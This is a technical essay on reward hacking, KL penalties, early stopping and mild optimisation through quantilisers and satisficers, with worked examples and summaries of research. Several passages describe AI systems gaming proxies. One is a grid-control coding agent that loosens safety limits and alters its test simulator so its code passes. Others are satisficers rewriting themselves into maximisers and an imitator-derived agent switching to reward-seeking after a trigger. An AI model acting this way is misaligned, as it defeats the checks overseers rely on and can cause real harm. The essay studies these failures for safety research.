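The penalty of 0.24 describes the halted run well if only the best-fitting value changes, but not if the starting point, the steepness of the loss or the length of training changes. Someone who only wants to use the finished model can ignore these limits, but they matter to a developer who plans to resume training or repeat it on other data.

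### An objective that every model minimises

For any trained model with final weights $w_{\text{end}}$, we can write down the objective

$$\|w-w_{\text{end}}\|^2$$

which asks only that the weights be close to the ones the model already has. The model minimises it perfectly. So does a network that has memorised random labels, or one that nobody has trained at all, each with its own final weights in the formula. The bare statement that a model is the optimum of some objective therefore rules nothing out.

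The same method works for policies. Direct preference optimisation relies on the fact that a policy $\pi$ is optimal, under a KL penalty of strength $\beta$, for the reward $\beta\ln(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. This holds for any policy that gives some probability to every response the reference policy can give. Suppose a bug in the training program leaves a policy that gives the ordinary answer 20% of the time, the good one 50% and the exploit 30%. With $\beta=1$, that policy is exactly optimal for rewards of −1.50, 1.71 and 3.40. These rewards describe the policy the bug produced, but nobody could have used them to predict it.

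Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, raised a similar complaint in a discussion of a network that steers a mouse through mazes. During training, the cheese was always in the top-right corner. Turner predicted that in new mazes the mouse would tend to head for that corner and look for cheese once there, and he says the results matched his prediction. Countless reward functions match the training reward on the training mazes but differ elsewhere, and most of them would not have produced this behaviour. Turner objected that one can nearly always find a reward function that fits the behaviour after the fact, but this does not help predict behaviour beforehand. A defender replied that a policy can be optimal for a reward function that the network does not represent internally. That is correct, but it does not tell us which reward function to use to predict behaviour in the next maze.

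A redescription is informative if someone can write down the new objective without looking at the trained model, and that objective predicts the results of other runs. The L2 and KL penalties meet this test if training comes close to the penalised optimum. Early stopping in linear regression also meets it when the engineer fixes the stopping time in advance, because the matching penalties depend on the inputs and not on the values the model has to predict. If the engineer stops based on validation error instead, nobody knows the matching penalties until the run ends.

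An objective can be correct but nearly useless, as AdamW shows. At the settings considered earlier, its implied limit is so far above the size of a typical weight that an engineer can infer almost nothing from it about where the weights will end up. When an engineer stops training a deep network early, the only exact substitute objective available in general is the trivial one.

### Whether a stopping rule adds a second objective

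Stopping by a separate measure raises a further question, because the engineer then uses two scores. The question came up in the comments on LawrenceC's December 2022 critical summary of *shard theory*, a research programme that Turner started with Quintin Pope to explain how rewards in training shape what an agent values. In the post, LawrenceC argued that reinforcement learning selects for agents that earn high reward, and that the wider the range of training tasks, the fewer imperfect stand-ins for reward will do well on all of them.

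Steven Byrnes, another researcher, objected that programmers do not want reward hacking and would design the training so that this selection does not find the global optimum. LawrenceC asked how the programmers would decide when to stop, and guessed that they would stop when a second proxy reward was high. LawrenceC argued that the whole process would then still select for the sum of the two rewards, and added that reinforcement learning with explicit regularisation is in general reinforcement learning on a different cost function.

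Turner disagreed about stopping, because no gradient flows through the stopping rule. If the program trained on the sum, the second reward would affect the direction of every step. With a stopping rule, the first reward alone determines the path, and the second only determines where on it training stops. Turner first called the two processes "not at all similar" and later softened this to "in many ways extremely dissimilar".

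The three-answer example, with its proxy rewards of 0, 1 and 5, shows how much this matters. Suppose training without a penalty follows the idealised path described earlier, which passes through the optimum for every strength of KL penalty. The good answer's share rises from 9% to a peak of 13%, at which point the exploit's share is 17%, and then falls. No stopping rule can do better than 13% on this path. The table compares stopping when a second measure peaks with training on the sum of both scores until the policy stops changing:

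| Second measure | Stopping at its peak | Training on the sum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point for the good answer, 0 for the others | 13% good, 17% exploit | 100% exploit |
| The same, but −5 points for the exploit | 9% good, 1% exploit | 100% good |

In the first row, the exploit still has the highest total, so training on the sum ends in a collapse that the stopping rule avoids. In the second row, the good answer has the highest total, but the stopping rule halts training immediately because every step along the path adds more harm from the exploit than benefit from the good answer. The claim about a sum is therefore wrong if taken literally. It is still true, in a weaker sense, that engineers end up with models that do well on the second measure compared with other models on the same path.

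Turner also argued that the second measure could have only a small effect. If engineers train a model 12 times from different random seeds and keep the best, they apply at most $\log_2 12\approx 3.6$ bits of selection, which Turner thought was far too little to count as meaningfully selecting for the sum.

The number of bits measures how unusual the chosen run is, while the benefit grows with how much the runs' scores vary. If the scores follow a bell curve, the best of 12 is on average about 1.6 standard deviations above the mean, which is a negligible gain when the runs are nearly identical. A rule that picks among 1,000 checkpoints could supply up to 10 bits, although the effective number is lower because neighbouring checkpoints are very similar.

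Engineers also usually choose more than once, because they change the reward, data or settings and train again, often building on the version that did best. Twenty rounds of picking one option out of 12 could supply up to 72 bits of selection. So although a single stopping decision is weak selection, as Turner says, the selection over a long development process may not be weak.

Even strong selection can act only on what the engineers observe. Turner compared this to hiring a dogsitter. The owner can reject a candidate who steals during the interview, but cannot watch what the successful candidate does alone in the house. LawrenceC raised a related worry that developers might judge the model by the same proxy they trained it on. A stopping rule would then add no new information about quality.

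Another reader suggested settling the matter with an experiment in the style of Gao and colleagues. The researchers would be limited to a fixed number of the gold reward model's judgements. They would train two reward models on different samples of these judgements, optimise the policy against one and use the other to decide when to stop. They could then look for the way of using the same data that yields the most gold reward. The reader also suggested training the stopping model on altered or unusually difficult examples.

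To test LawrenceC's claim directly, the researchers would also need to train policies on the sum of the two reward models. If these policies gave much the same answers as the early-stopped ones, the sum would describe early stopping well. The choice of samples also matters, because two reward models trained on similar data will probably share some errors, such as overrating long answers, and neither stopping early nor adding the scores would correct those.

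### What endless training would mean

LawrenceC conceded that one could make a stronger objection by accepting that an agent trained to convergence might well care about reward, but arguing that nobody will ever train one for that long. Turner went further and doubted that the limit of infinite training is well defined for real-world agents.

One difficulty is that "infinite data" does not specify the mixture of tasks. Suppose a model with a single weight is trained on two tasks, with losses $(w-3)^2$ and $(w-5)^2$. With equal amounts of data from both, the best weight is 4. If 90% of the data comes from the first task, it is 3.2. More data does not determine which mixture to use. Turner also asked whether the data or the training time should go to infinity first, and what happens if the agent can interfere with its own training, for instance by setting its learning rate to zero.

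Exploration causes a deeper problem. Turner imagined that AlphaStar, a system that plays the video game StarCraft, could earn a million points through a glitch that required 300 precise actions. Training reinforces only what the agent has actually done, so an agent that never stumbles on the glitch never learns to use it. If each attempt had the same small chance $p$ of finding the glitch, the chance of finding it at least once in $T$ attempts would be

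$$1-(1-p)^T$$

which approaches certainty as $T$ grows. But training also makes the agent repeat strategies that already work, so $p$ may shrink. If it starts at one in a thousand and halves after every attempt, the chance of ever finding the glitch stays below 0.2%, even with infinitely many attempts. The outcome of endless training then depends on how quickly exploration fades, which the reward function does not determine.

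These doubts apply mainly to agents that generate their own training data. Ridge regression on a fixed dataset has a single optimum, and gradient descent with a suitable learning rate converges to it. The KL-penalised objective also has a well-defined optimum for a given prompt, reward and reference policy, but it is uncertain whether any amount of real training would find responses that the reference policy almost never gives.

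### Predictions that need only a direction

The critic's argument also assumes that describing training as optimisation means predicting from the optimum. Many useful predictions need only the direction in which training moves the model. On the idealised path for reinforcement learning, this direction has a simple formula. Let $x$ be the amount of training so far, measured as the number of rounds times the step size, and let $q$ be any numerical feature of a response, such as its length. Then

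$$\frac{d}{dx}\,\mathbb{E}[q] = \operatorname{Cov}(r,q)$$

The covariance on the right is positive if, among the responses the policy currently gives, those with more of the feature tend to get higher rewards. For example, if longer answers score higher on average, the average length goes up. When $q$ is the reward itself, the covariance becomes the variance of the reward, which is never negative, so the expected reward never falls. This holds even if the policy never gets near an optimum.

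Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives an example of over-optimisation in which a model learns to write long, confident-sounding answers that are no more helpful. A developer who notices that the reward model gives higher scores to such answers can expect training to produce more of them, even without knowing which answer would score highest.

But the direction can change during training. In the three-answer example, the good answer has a reward of 1, so its share grows while the average reward is below 1 and shrinks once the average passes 1. The developer has to recompute the covariance as the policy changes, because a forecast from the starting policy alone would miss this reversal. Real training also deviates from the formula because the network cannot change the probability of each response separately and individual steps can temporarily make the objective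 worse.

Several predictions depend on training reaching the optimum or coming close to it. These include that a network will fit every noisy example, that a policy will find a glitch it has never tried, and that a policy will give the same answer every time. LawrenceC, borrowing a comparison from the researcher Rohin Shah, likened the view of reward as the agent's target to Newtonian mechanics, a good first approximation that breaks down in some conditions.

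The optimum can even be misleading about how training first changes a policy. Without a penalty, the optimal policy in the three-answer example always gives the exploit, yet training at first increases the variety of answers, because the good answer and the exploit both become more common at the expense of the ordinary one.

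## Mild optimisation: satisficers, quantilisers and soft optimisation

Early stopping, weight decay and KL penalties limit optimisation during training. AI safety researchers have also asked how to limit it in the finished system, so that the system pursues its goal without maximising it. They call this mild or soft optimisation. One of their proposals, the quantiliser, has an exact bound on expected harm, so we can compare it directly with a KL penalty.

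### Painting one car pink

Eliezer Yudkowsky's Arbital article *Mild optimization* illustrates the idea with a powerful AI system that is asked to paint one car pink. A mild optimiser paints the car and stops. A maximiser may carry on, and capping its utility does not prevent this. Even if its utility is 1 when at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise, it can never be certain of success. It prefers a 99.99% chance of a pink car to a 99.9% chance, so it always has a reason to add another coat of paint or paint a spare car.

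Mild optimisation differs from low impact, which aims to change as little as possible beyond what the task requires. A system that minimises its side effects as hard as it can may find a strange plan that exploits a flaw in how its designers measured them. A mild system would stop looking for better plans once the side effects were fairly small. Arbital recommends combining the two.

Mildness also differs from weakness, because a mild system would hold back even when it could do more. A chess program that looks only two moves ahead plays badly, but it still plays the best move it can find, and on a faster computer it would look further. Low effort isn't enough to make a system mild either, because a capable system could save itself work by building a second AI that optimises without restraint.

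### Why a satisficer may build a maximiser

A satisficer accepts any option that is good enough. Suppose it accepts any plan with at least a 95% chance of producing a pink car. It might choose a modest plan, but the rule doesn't require it to, because an extreme plan with a 99.999999% chance also passes the test.

Armstrong (2011) argued in *Satisficers want to become maximisers* that a satisficer that can rewrite itself can easily reach its target by becoming a maximiser. A maximiser always takes the action with the highest expected utility, so it does at least as well as a satisficer with the same utility function. If becoming a maximiser is simpler than working out a detailed plan, the satisficer may well choose that option.

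In a reader's example, a satisficer that wants an expected nine paperclips enters a game show that starts with a coin toss. If it loses the toss, it gets eight paperclips. If it wins, the host offers it nine, and if it turns these down, it gets ten. A satisficer would accept the nine, so its expected prize before the toss is 8.5, below its target. A maximiser would turn down the nine to get ten, so its expected prize is nine. The satisficer can therefore reach its target by turning itself into a maximiser before the toss.

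Other readers objected that the satisficer could commit to the better strategy at the start. It would then not need to rewrite itself, but it would still behave like a maximiser. Another objection was that a satisficer already sure of reaching its target has no reason to change. It also has no reason to avoid changing, unless its designers specify how it should choose among acceptable plans. The argument therefore shows that satisficers may become maximisers, which is weaker than the claim in the post's title.

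The definition of the target matters too. A $10^{-100}$ chance of $10^{101}$ paperclips meets a target of nine expected paperclips, because its expected value is ten paperclips. Counting only the first nine paperclips rules out this gamble. But an agent that maximises the expected value of that capped count has the same problem as the car-painting maximiser.

### Quantilisers

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed an alternative called a quantiliser, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises. The designers choose a trusted source of actions, such as a model of what a person would do. The quantiliser ranks the source's actions by expected utility and picks at random from the best fraction $q$. With $q=0.1$, it picks from the top 10%. With $q=1$, it imitates the source, and as $q$ approaches zero, its choice approaches the best action the source could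 produce.

Let $D(a)$ be the probability that the source takes action $a$. The quantiliser takes each action in the top fraction with probability $D(a)/q$ and never takes the others. (An action on the boundary gets whatever probability is left.) So for every action,

$$Q(a) \le \frac{D(a)}{q}$$

Now let $c(a)$ be the harm that action $a$ does, which the designers may know nothing about except that it is never negative. Multiplying both sides by $c(a)$ and adding up over all actions gives

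$$\sum_a Q(a)\,c(a) \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\sum_a D(a)\,c(a)$$

A quantiliser's expected harm is at most $1/q$ times the harm expected from its source, even if nobody knows which actions are harmful. If a human operator causes £100 of unnoticed damage per decision on average, a quantiliser with $q=0.1$ based on that operator causes at most £1,000 per decision on average.

Taylor also proved that no other rule does better under this kind of limit. Suppose the designers allow no action to become more than ten times as likely as it was under the source. They get the most utility by multiplying the probability of the best actions by ten until the probabilities add up to 1, which is what a quantiliser does. A rule that makes any action more than ten times as likely has a weaker guarantee, because all the harm might lie in that action. A commenter on *Explained Simply*, a LessWrong post about quantilisers,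 considers this the important part of Taylor's work because developers already use a KL penalty to keep policies close to a reference.

MIRI presents the quantiliser as a possible answer to the objection that a satisficer might build a maximiser. Building one may be a good way to satisfice, but a person would hardly ever do it. If building a maximiser accounts for one in a billion decisions in the distribution the quantiliser samples from, a quantiliser with $q=0.1$ would build one at most once in 100 million decisions.

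### What the guarantee requires

The guarantee limits harm to a multiple of the trusted source's own, so it offers little protection if the source sometimes does something catastrophic. The limit also applies to harms before any benefits are subtracted. Suppose a source's actions have large hidden effects, with harms and benefits that each average £100 and cancel out. A quantiliser with $q=0.1$ might select only the harmful actions, causing an average of £1,000 of harm with none of the benefit.

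Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, found that quantilising gives the best guarantee when an action's true value can fall far below its proxy score but can exceed it only by a limited amount. If the true value can differ from the score without limit in both directions, only exact imitation of the source has any guarantee. If it can exceed the score without limit but fall below it only by a limited amount, the best guarantee comes from either imitation or plain optimisation.

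Repeated use can also weaken a quantiliser's safety guarantee. A quantiliser with $q=1/8$ makes any single action at most 8 times as likely as under the source distribution, but two decisions in a row can make a particular pair of actions 64 times as likely. If the harms from each decision add up, the total expected harm is still at most 8 times the source's, but it can reach 64 times when harm depends on the combination of actions.

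Taylor illustrated this with a program that buys or sells one share every minute. The trusted source chooses between the two at random with equal odds. Another computer happens to record each purchase as a 0 and each sale as a 1, and after a million minutes it runs the recorded bits as software. A trading program could write the code for a dangerous AI without making any single trade more than twice as likely as the source would.

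Quantilising over whole plans would restore the guarantee, but the number of possible plans grows exponentially with their length. Vanessa Kosoy's *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* (2018) gives an efficient algorithm for decisions with many steps. It treats the unknown harm as a penalty at each step, so it does not cover harm that arises only from a combination of steps.

Carey also tested quantilisers in three simple games with deliberately flawed proxy rewards. In one, a simulated one-legged robot was rewarded for leaning forward when the true aim was to keep moving, and an agent trained to maximise the lean fell over. In all three games, the maximiser earned a high proxy reward but a low true one, and the quantilisers did better. With $q=0.01$, the quantiliser also clearly beat plain imitation of human players in the robot game, but quantilisers did somewhat worse than imitation in the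 other two. One of those was a pinball game, the only game to which the theory's guarantee applied. The quantilisers were neural networks trained to copy the best-scoring demonstrations, so they only approximated the rule in the proof.

### How much likelier an action can become

The quantiliser's guarantee depends on capping the density ratio, which is how many times more likely an action is under the new policy than under the reference policy. We can calculate the same ratio for methods that developers already use with language models.

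Best-of-$n$ sampling caps the density ratio at $n$. It can return a response only if that response comes up in the $n$ draws, and the chance of this is at most $n$ times the chance in a single draw. By the same proof as before, the expected harm is at most $n$ times the reference policy's. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this ratio over the policy's own responses, so limiting it doesn't stop a few responses from having very large ratios.

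The example with three possible answers, whose proxy rewards are 0, 1 and 5, shows the difference:

| Method | Ordinary | Good | Exploit | Expected proxy reward | KL divergence (nats) | Largest density ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 90% | 9% | 1% | 0.14 | 0 | 1 |
| Quantiliser, $q=0.1$ | 0% | 90% | 10% | 1.40 | 2.30 | 10 |
| Best-of-10 | 35% | 56% | 9.6% | 1.03 | 0.90 | 9.6 |
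| KL penalty, $\beta=1.4$ | 63% | 13% | 25% | 1.36 | 0.61 | 25 |
| KL penalty, $\beta=1$ | 34% | 9% | 56% | 2.92 | 1.95 | 56 |

With $\beta=1$, the KL-penalised policy diverges less from the reference policy than the quantiliser does, yet produces the exploit more than five times as often. With $\beta=1.4$, it gets about the same proxy reward as the quantiliser with about a quarter of the divergence, but still produces the exploit 25% of the time. Wahi (2026) makes the same point more generally in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*: a small change can concentrate probability on an exploit already near the starting policy, so distance alone cannot rank methods by how vulnerable they are.

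The example is favourable to the quantiliser because the good answer and the exploit together make up exactly the top 10%. With $q=0.01$, the quantiliser would give the exploit every time. The exploit would then be 100 times as likely as under the reference policy, which the guarantee still allows.

The gap widens for rare events. Suppose the reference policy does something disastrous one time in a million, and the proxy scores the disaster far above everything else. A policy with a KL budget of 2 nats can raise its probability to $x$, where

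$$x\ln\frac{x}{10^{-6}} + (1-x)\ln\frac{1-x}{1-10^{-6}} = 2$$

The solution is about 18%. A quantiliser with $q=e^{-2}\approx 0.135$ also stays within 2 nats, but it can make the disaster at most 7.4 times as likely, or 7.4 in a million. If the disaster's base probability were a thousand times lower, the quantiliser's limit would also fall by a factor of a thousand, while the limit under the KL budget would fall only from 18% to about 11%.

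A KL penalty caps the density ratio if the proxy scores have a limited range. The formula for the optimum implies that no response can become more than $e^{(r_{\max}-r_{\min})/\beta}$ times as likely. With scores from 0 to 5, a cap of ten requires a $\beta$ of about 2.17. The expected proxy reward is then 0.56, compared with 1.40 for the quantiliser with the same cap.

Some objectives that combine reward with imitation offer no such protection. Carey's post *When to use quantilization* points out that many of them choose a single action, which may be one the source almost never takes. Suppose an agent scores each answer by its proxy reward plus the logarithm of its reference probability, and picks the answer with the highest score. The scores are −0.11 for the ordinary answer, −1.41 for the good one and 0.39 for the exploit, so the agent always gives the exploit. The KL penalty with $\beta=1$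 uses the same logarithm but also rewards variety, so the agent gives the exploit only 56% of the time.

### Choosing how mild to be

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, under fairly general conditions, the true reward has at most one turning point as optimisation of a proxy gets stronger. If the true reward rises and then falls, there is a single best amount of optimisation. Finding that amount directly would require the true reward, which developers don't have.

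Carey's analysis suggests a way to choose $q$ without it. Suppose the proxy never underestimates an action's true value and overestimates it by $k$ on average across the source's actions. The overestimate behaves like the harm in Taylor's proof, so a quantiliser's expected true value is at least its expected proxy score minus $k/q$.

For example, let the source's proxy scores be spread evenly between 0 and 1. The average score in the top fraction $q$ is $1-q/2$. With $k=0.02$, the guarantees are:

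| $q$ | Expected proxy score | Guaranteed true value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (imitation) | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| 0.2 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.75 |
| 0.02 | 0.99 | −0.01 |

The best choice is $q=\sqrt{2k}$, or 0.2 here. A more accurate proxy justifies more optimisation. If the proxy were four times as accurate, with $k=0.005$, the best $q$ would fall to 0.1 and the guarantee would rise to 0.90.

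Jeremy Gillen developed this idea in a January 2023 post listed on LessWrong's *Mild Optimization* page. In Gillen's version, the agent learns a probability distribution over what people might want. Its designers then use a generalisation bound, an upper limit on a model's average error on new data from the same source. They can estimate this bound from held-out examples, much as engineers use a validation set to decide when to stop training. The agent chooses the mixture of policies with the best worst case across all utility functions consistent with the bound.

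The result is often a quantiliser, but sometimes it also excludes the highest-scoring policies because their scores are too uncertain to trust. The agent therefore optimises less in unfamiliar situations.

Gillen demonstrated the method only on toy problems and noted that its limit on capability would be tempting to bypass. The bound covers average error over behaviour like that of the trusted source but constrains the error on any particular rare action only weakly, so the method has to assume the worst case as $q$ shrinks. Gillen warned that such an agent might still build a maximiser, and suggested adding a penalty for gaining much more power than expected.

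### Aiming at a target

Quantilisers still rank actions by a utility function. SatisfIA's *Aspiration-based, non-maximizing AI agent designs* describes a project to build agents without one. These agents try to make the expected value of some quantity equal to a target, called an aspiration. Maximising the quantity would usually overshoot the target, so they would not do it, whereas a satisficer might, because it accepts anything above its target.

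Suppose an agent wants an average of four apples and the market sells packs of three. It can buy one pack two-thirds of the time and two packs otherwise. SatisfIA proves that an agent with a correct model of the world can hit any target between the lowest and highest averages it could achieve. For longer tasks, the agent sets a new target after each step so that the overall average is preserved.

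An agent can hit a target average in dangerous ways. If told to restore the Earth's average temperature, it could choose at random between causing an ice age and causing a runaway greenhouse effect, with probabilities that give the right average. But there are usually many ways to reach a target and only a few to maximise a quantity, so the designers can favour plans that have less variable results or change the environment less.

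The project assumes that people write the decision rule by hand and keep it separate from the agent's model of the world. This rules out a single neural network that learns its own way of making decisions, so the design differs greatly from current language models. Quantilisers may also be hard to build, and LessWrong's *Quantilization* describes them as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design.

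### When more capability leads to catastrophe

The case for mild optimisation depends on how bad full optimisation would be. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives conditions under which a sufficiently capable agent does catastrophic harm by maximising a fixed objective that depends only on outcomes, not on how the agent achieves them.

One of their examples is a coding agent that runs the software for an energy grid. Its proxy reward depends on the number of outages and on whether its code passes safety simulations. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the limits that trigger them. It then alters the simulator so that its code keeps passing. The danger comes from the agent's competence, since an incompetent agent would struggle to get any change accepted.

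Marklund and colleagues call performance catastrophic if it falls below a threshold $V^\dagger$ that lies between two baselines. The first is the value of the best policy someone could choose knowing nothing about the environment or the designers' wishes. For the energy grid, this is roughly the value of leaving the current system alone. The second is the value that results when a highly capable agent maximises a reward unrelated to what the designers want. They assume this is much worse than the first, because the agent would rearrange the world for an arbitrary purpose.

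They then prove a lower limit on the information that a safe proxy must contain about the true reward:

$$\text{bits} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{p}\;D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(V^\dagger\,\|\,\varepsilon\big)$$

Here $p$ is the highest probability, averaged over possible environments, with which a capable agent could bring about any particular outcome. The number $\varepsilon$ is the value of optimising an unrelated reward plus half its standard deviation. The divergence, measured in bits, is between two coins that land heads with probabilities $V^\dagger$ and $\varepsilon$.

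The factor $1/p$ arises because the designers fix the proxy before the agent learns which outcomes it can reach. Suppose the possible outcomes fall into 1,000 groups, and the agent will be able to reach only one group. It will pick the highest-scoring outcome in that group, so a safe outcome must score highest in every group. Specifying such a proxy takes about 1,000 times as much information as identifying one safe outcome.

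Marklund and colleagues suggest that a safe proxy might require millions or billions of terabytes, but this depends heavily on the inputs. With $V^\dagger=0.5$, $\varepsilon=0.01$ and $p=10^{-9}$, the formula gives about 2.3 billion bits, or 290 megabytes, which is not prohibitive. For the divergence alone to reach a terabyte, $\varepsilon$ would need almost five trillion zeros after the decimal point. The formula gives only a lower limit, so the true requirement could be much higher.

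The theorem also assumes that the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of any other. A second version allows groups of similar outcomes to share the same value, and $p$ then refers to reaching a group. Marklund and colleagues argue that $p$ could still be tiny, because similar outcomes may be reachable or unreachable together. But if a capable agent could reach one broad group half the time, the formula would require fewer than five bits with the same $V^\dagger$ and $\varepsilon$. Whether the result is alarming therefore depends largely on how far judgements about some outcomes carry over to others.

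Their remedy is to limit the agent's capability. They start from $P_0$, an even mixture of the best policies that someone could choose without any information, and let the agent maximise

$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_P[\text{proxy reward}] - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,P_0)$$

This is the KL-penalised objective with $\beta=1/\lambda$. They prove that, however few bits the proxy is allowed to contain, some proxy and some positive $\lambda$ give a higher expected true reward than the uninformed baseline, provided only that the policies in $P_0$ sometimes differ in true value. They call this Goldilocks' Law because too much optimisation leads to catastrophe while the right amount is better than none.

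The covariance formula from the previous section explains why a little optimisation can help. As $\lambda$ rises from zero, the true reward initially changes at a rate equal to its covariance with the proxy under $P_0$, so optimising a proxy with even a slight positive correlation helps at first. But the theorem only establishes that such a proxy exists. If the correlation is negative, as in the earlier case where the exploit lost 5 points, even the smallest amount of optimisation lowers the true reward.

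Marklund and colleagues describe KL penalties and early stopping as ways to limit what an agent learns about its environment. In their formula, however, the agent knows its environment fully and holds back because of the penalty, so it is mild rather than weak. They would also like designers to keep updating the objective as the agent acts, since their result on catastrophe applies only to objectives fixed in advance. Most current models stop learning before release and do not explicitly maximise an objective while in use. Marklund and colleagues leave open when such models are safe.

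## Where a KL penalty fails to limit harm

A KL penalty limits only the average logarithm of a policy's density ratio, so a policy can make a very rare response much more common with only a small increase in KL divergence, as in the earlier comparison with quantilisers. Raising a one-in-a-million response to 1%, while keeping all other responses in proportion, gives a divergence of 0.08 nats, and doing the same for a one-in-a-billion response gives 0.15 nats. How much harm this allows depends on how inaccurate the reward is for rare responses and on where the reference policy's probabilities come from.

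### Rewards with extreme errors

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats the proxy reward as the true value of a response plus an error. It shows that the protection a KL penalty offers depends on the error's tail, meaning how fast the probability of an error shrinks as its size grows. An error $X$ is heavy-tailed if this probability shrinks more slowly than any exponential, so that $e^{sx}\Pr(X>x)$ grows without limit as $x$ increases, for every positive $s$. Otherwise it is light-tailed. Bell curves have light tails, while financial returns have heavy ones because gains and losses are occasionally far larger than usual.

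The proof builds a policy that exploits the tail. Choose a high threshold $t$ and raise the probability of a reward above $t$ to $c/t$. Since each of these responses scores more than $t$, this adds about $c$ points or more to the average reward. The table shows the cost for $c=10$ with two kinds of tail:

| Threshold $t$ | New probability of exceeding it | KL cost if the tail is $t^{-3}$ (heavy) | KL cost if the tail is $e^{-t}$ (light) |
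|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.02 | 10.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

With the heavy tail, the policy gains at least ten points of proxy reward while its KL divergence shrinks towards zero. The same construction works for a gain of any size, so any KL budget above zero allows policies with arbitrarily high proxy reward.

The true value barely changes if its distribution has a light tail. If it follows a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, the $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$ bound described earlier limits the rise in its average to $0.2\sigma$ at a KL divergence of 0.02 nats and about $0.02\sigma$ at 0.0003 nats. Kwa and colleagues use the term "catastrophic Goodhart" for this outcome, in which the policy has an enormous proxy reward but is no more useful than the model it started from.

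When errors are light-tailed and independent of the true value, weakening the penalty keeps raising the average true value. For example, if the true value and the error are both normally distributed with variance 1, the optimal policy under a penalty of strength $\beta$ has an average true value $1/\beta$ higher than the starting policy's, so halving $\beta$ doubles the gain. Kwa and colleagues proved that for light-tailed, independent errors in general, the average true value grows without limit as $\beta$ approaches zero if the true value has no upper bound.

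It is a strong assumption that errors are independent of true value. In one of Kwa and colleagues' counterexamples, true value follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Responses within one standard deviation of the average have errors with a standard deviation of 2, and all others have no error. The errors average zero at every level of true value and have light tails. Yet almost all of the highest proxy scores belong to responses with near-average true value and large positive errors, so selecting for ever higher scores returns the average true value to where it started. Kwa and colleagues think that dependence of this general kind explains why Gao and colleagues saw over-optimisation even though reward models seem to have light tails.

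### Measuring the tails of reward models

Kwa and colleagues examined two real reward models, one with 1.4 billion weights and Starling, with 7 billion. They used each to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and also used Starling to score 16,000 responses from a chat model. Starling's rewards for the chat responses looked roughly like a bell curve, as did the smaller model's rewards for random tokens. Starling's rewards for random tokens were ambiguous.

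Random samples rarely reach the far tail, so the researchers also used a search algorithm to find text that the Starling reward model would overrate. The best sequence scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33 for the chat model, but the chat model would produce it with a probability of about $e^{-1340}$. A policy that gave this sequence 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from the chat model, and its average reward would be only about 0.02 points higher. Choosing the best of about 1.7 million ordinary responses would result in the same divergence.

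These measurements suggest that the errors were light-tailed too, though the search covered a tiny part of the possible text. Later evidence is less reassuring. In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a policy to attack a reward model with 8 billion weights by feeding it raw tokens, which need not form sensible text. Under a KL penalty, the rewards developed a heavier upper tail than a bell curve has. The attacked model's score kept rising during training, while a second reward model's score rose and then fell.

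Readers of *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, a LessWrong post about the theory, questioned whether the failure could go unnoticed. One pointed out that training can normally reinforce an extreme response only after the policy has produced it, and that developers could easily spot its outlying score. The post's author agreed and revised the post to say that detection could be "difficult" rather than "impossible", but still worried about future training methods whose internal workings people cannot inspect.

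Another reader expected the true value to have a heavy tail too. The author replied that the KL penalty would then determine almost nothing, because policies with very little divergence could have extreme true value, extreme error or both.

The theorem also shows only that bad policies exist within the budget. With heavy tails, the KL-penalised objective has no maximum, so the result of training depends on the algorithm. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that the reward and the divergence would both grow, which could still raise the true value. They are more pessimistic about a fixed KL budget. Once the average reward is very large, letting ordinary answers get worse reduces it by only a small fraction, and the divergence this saves allows more extreme errors.

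Putting upper and lower limits on a reward rules out unlimited gains, but it can introduce a different error. If developers cap the daily profit and loss that count towards a trading agent's reward, the agent has no more reason to avoid a ruinous loss than a smaller one that also exceeds the cap.

### An imitation of a trusted person

A KL penalty can also fail because of its reference policy. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, point out that language models start out as predictors of human text, so a KL penalty keeps the policy close to an imitation of people. That may not keep it close to the people themselves. Suppose a trusted person never takes some action, an imitator gives it a 1% chance, and the trained agent copies the imitator exactly. The person's divergence from the imitator is 0.01 nats and the agent's is zero, but the agent's divergence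 from the person is infinite.

Their main argument has four steps:

1. In an unfamiliar situation, past data cannot settle what the person would do, so a careful imitator leaves some probability on actions the person would never take.
2. A reward-seeking agent can make those actions its policy. If the imitator gives a whole course of action a probability of $p$, following it costs $\ln(1/p)$ nats.
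3. Policies that earn nearly the maximum reward are simple to describe, for example as a search for whatever scores best.
4. A good imitator favours simple explanations, so it is especially reluctant to rule out simple behaviour.

The proof uses an idealised imitator called Solomonoff induction, which assigns a weight to every computer program that might be producing the person's actions. A program of $\ell$ bits starts with weight $2^{-\ell}$, and the imitator updates the weights by Bayes' rule. For every program that predicts the person well, there is another that makes the same predictions until some event first happens, such as a situation in which the next action would send an email to the White House, and then switches to seeking reward. Until that event, both programs fit the data equally well, so the data cannot change their relative weights.

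If the switch takes $\Delta$ extra bits of code, the twin has at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times the weight of the original. An agent that behaves like the twins after the event therefore diverges from the imitator by at most $\Delta$ bits, or about $0.69\Delta$ nats. With $\Delta=20$, that is about 14 nats in total, however long the agent runs after the event. $\Delta$ depends mainly on how briefly a program can describe the reward and the triggering event.

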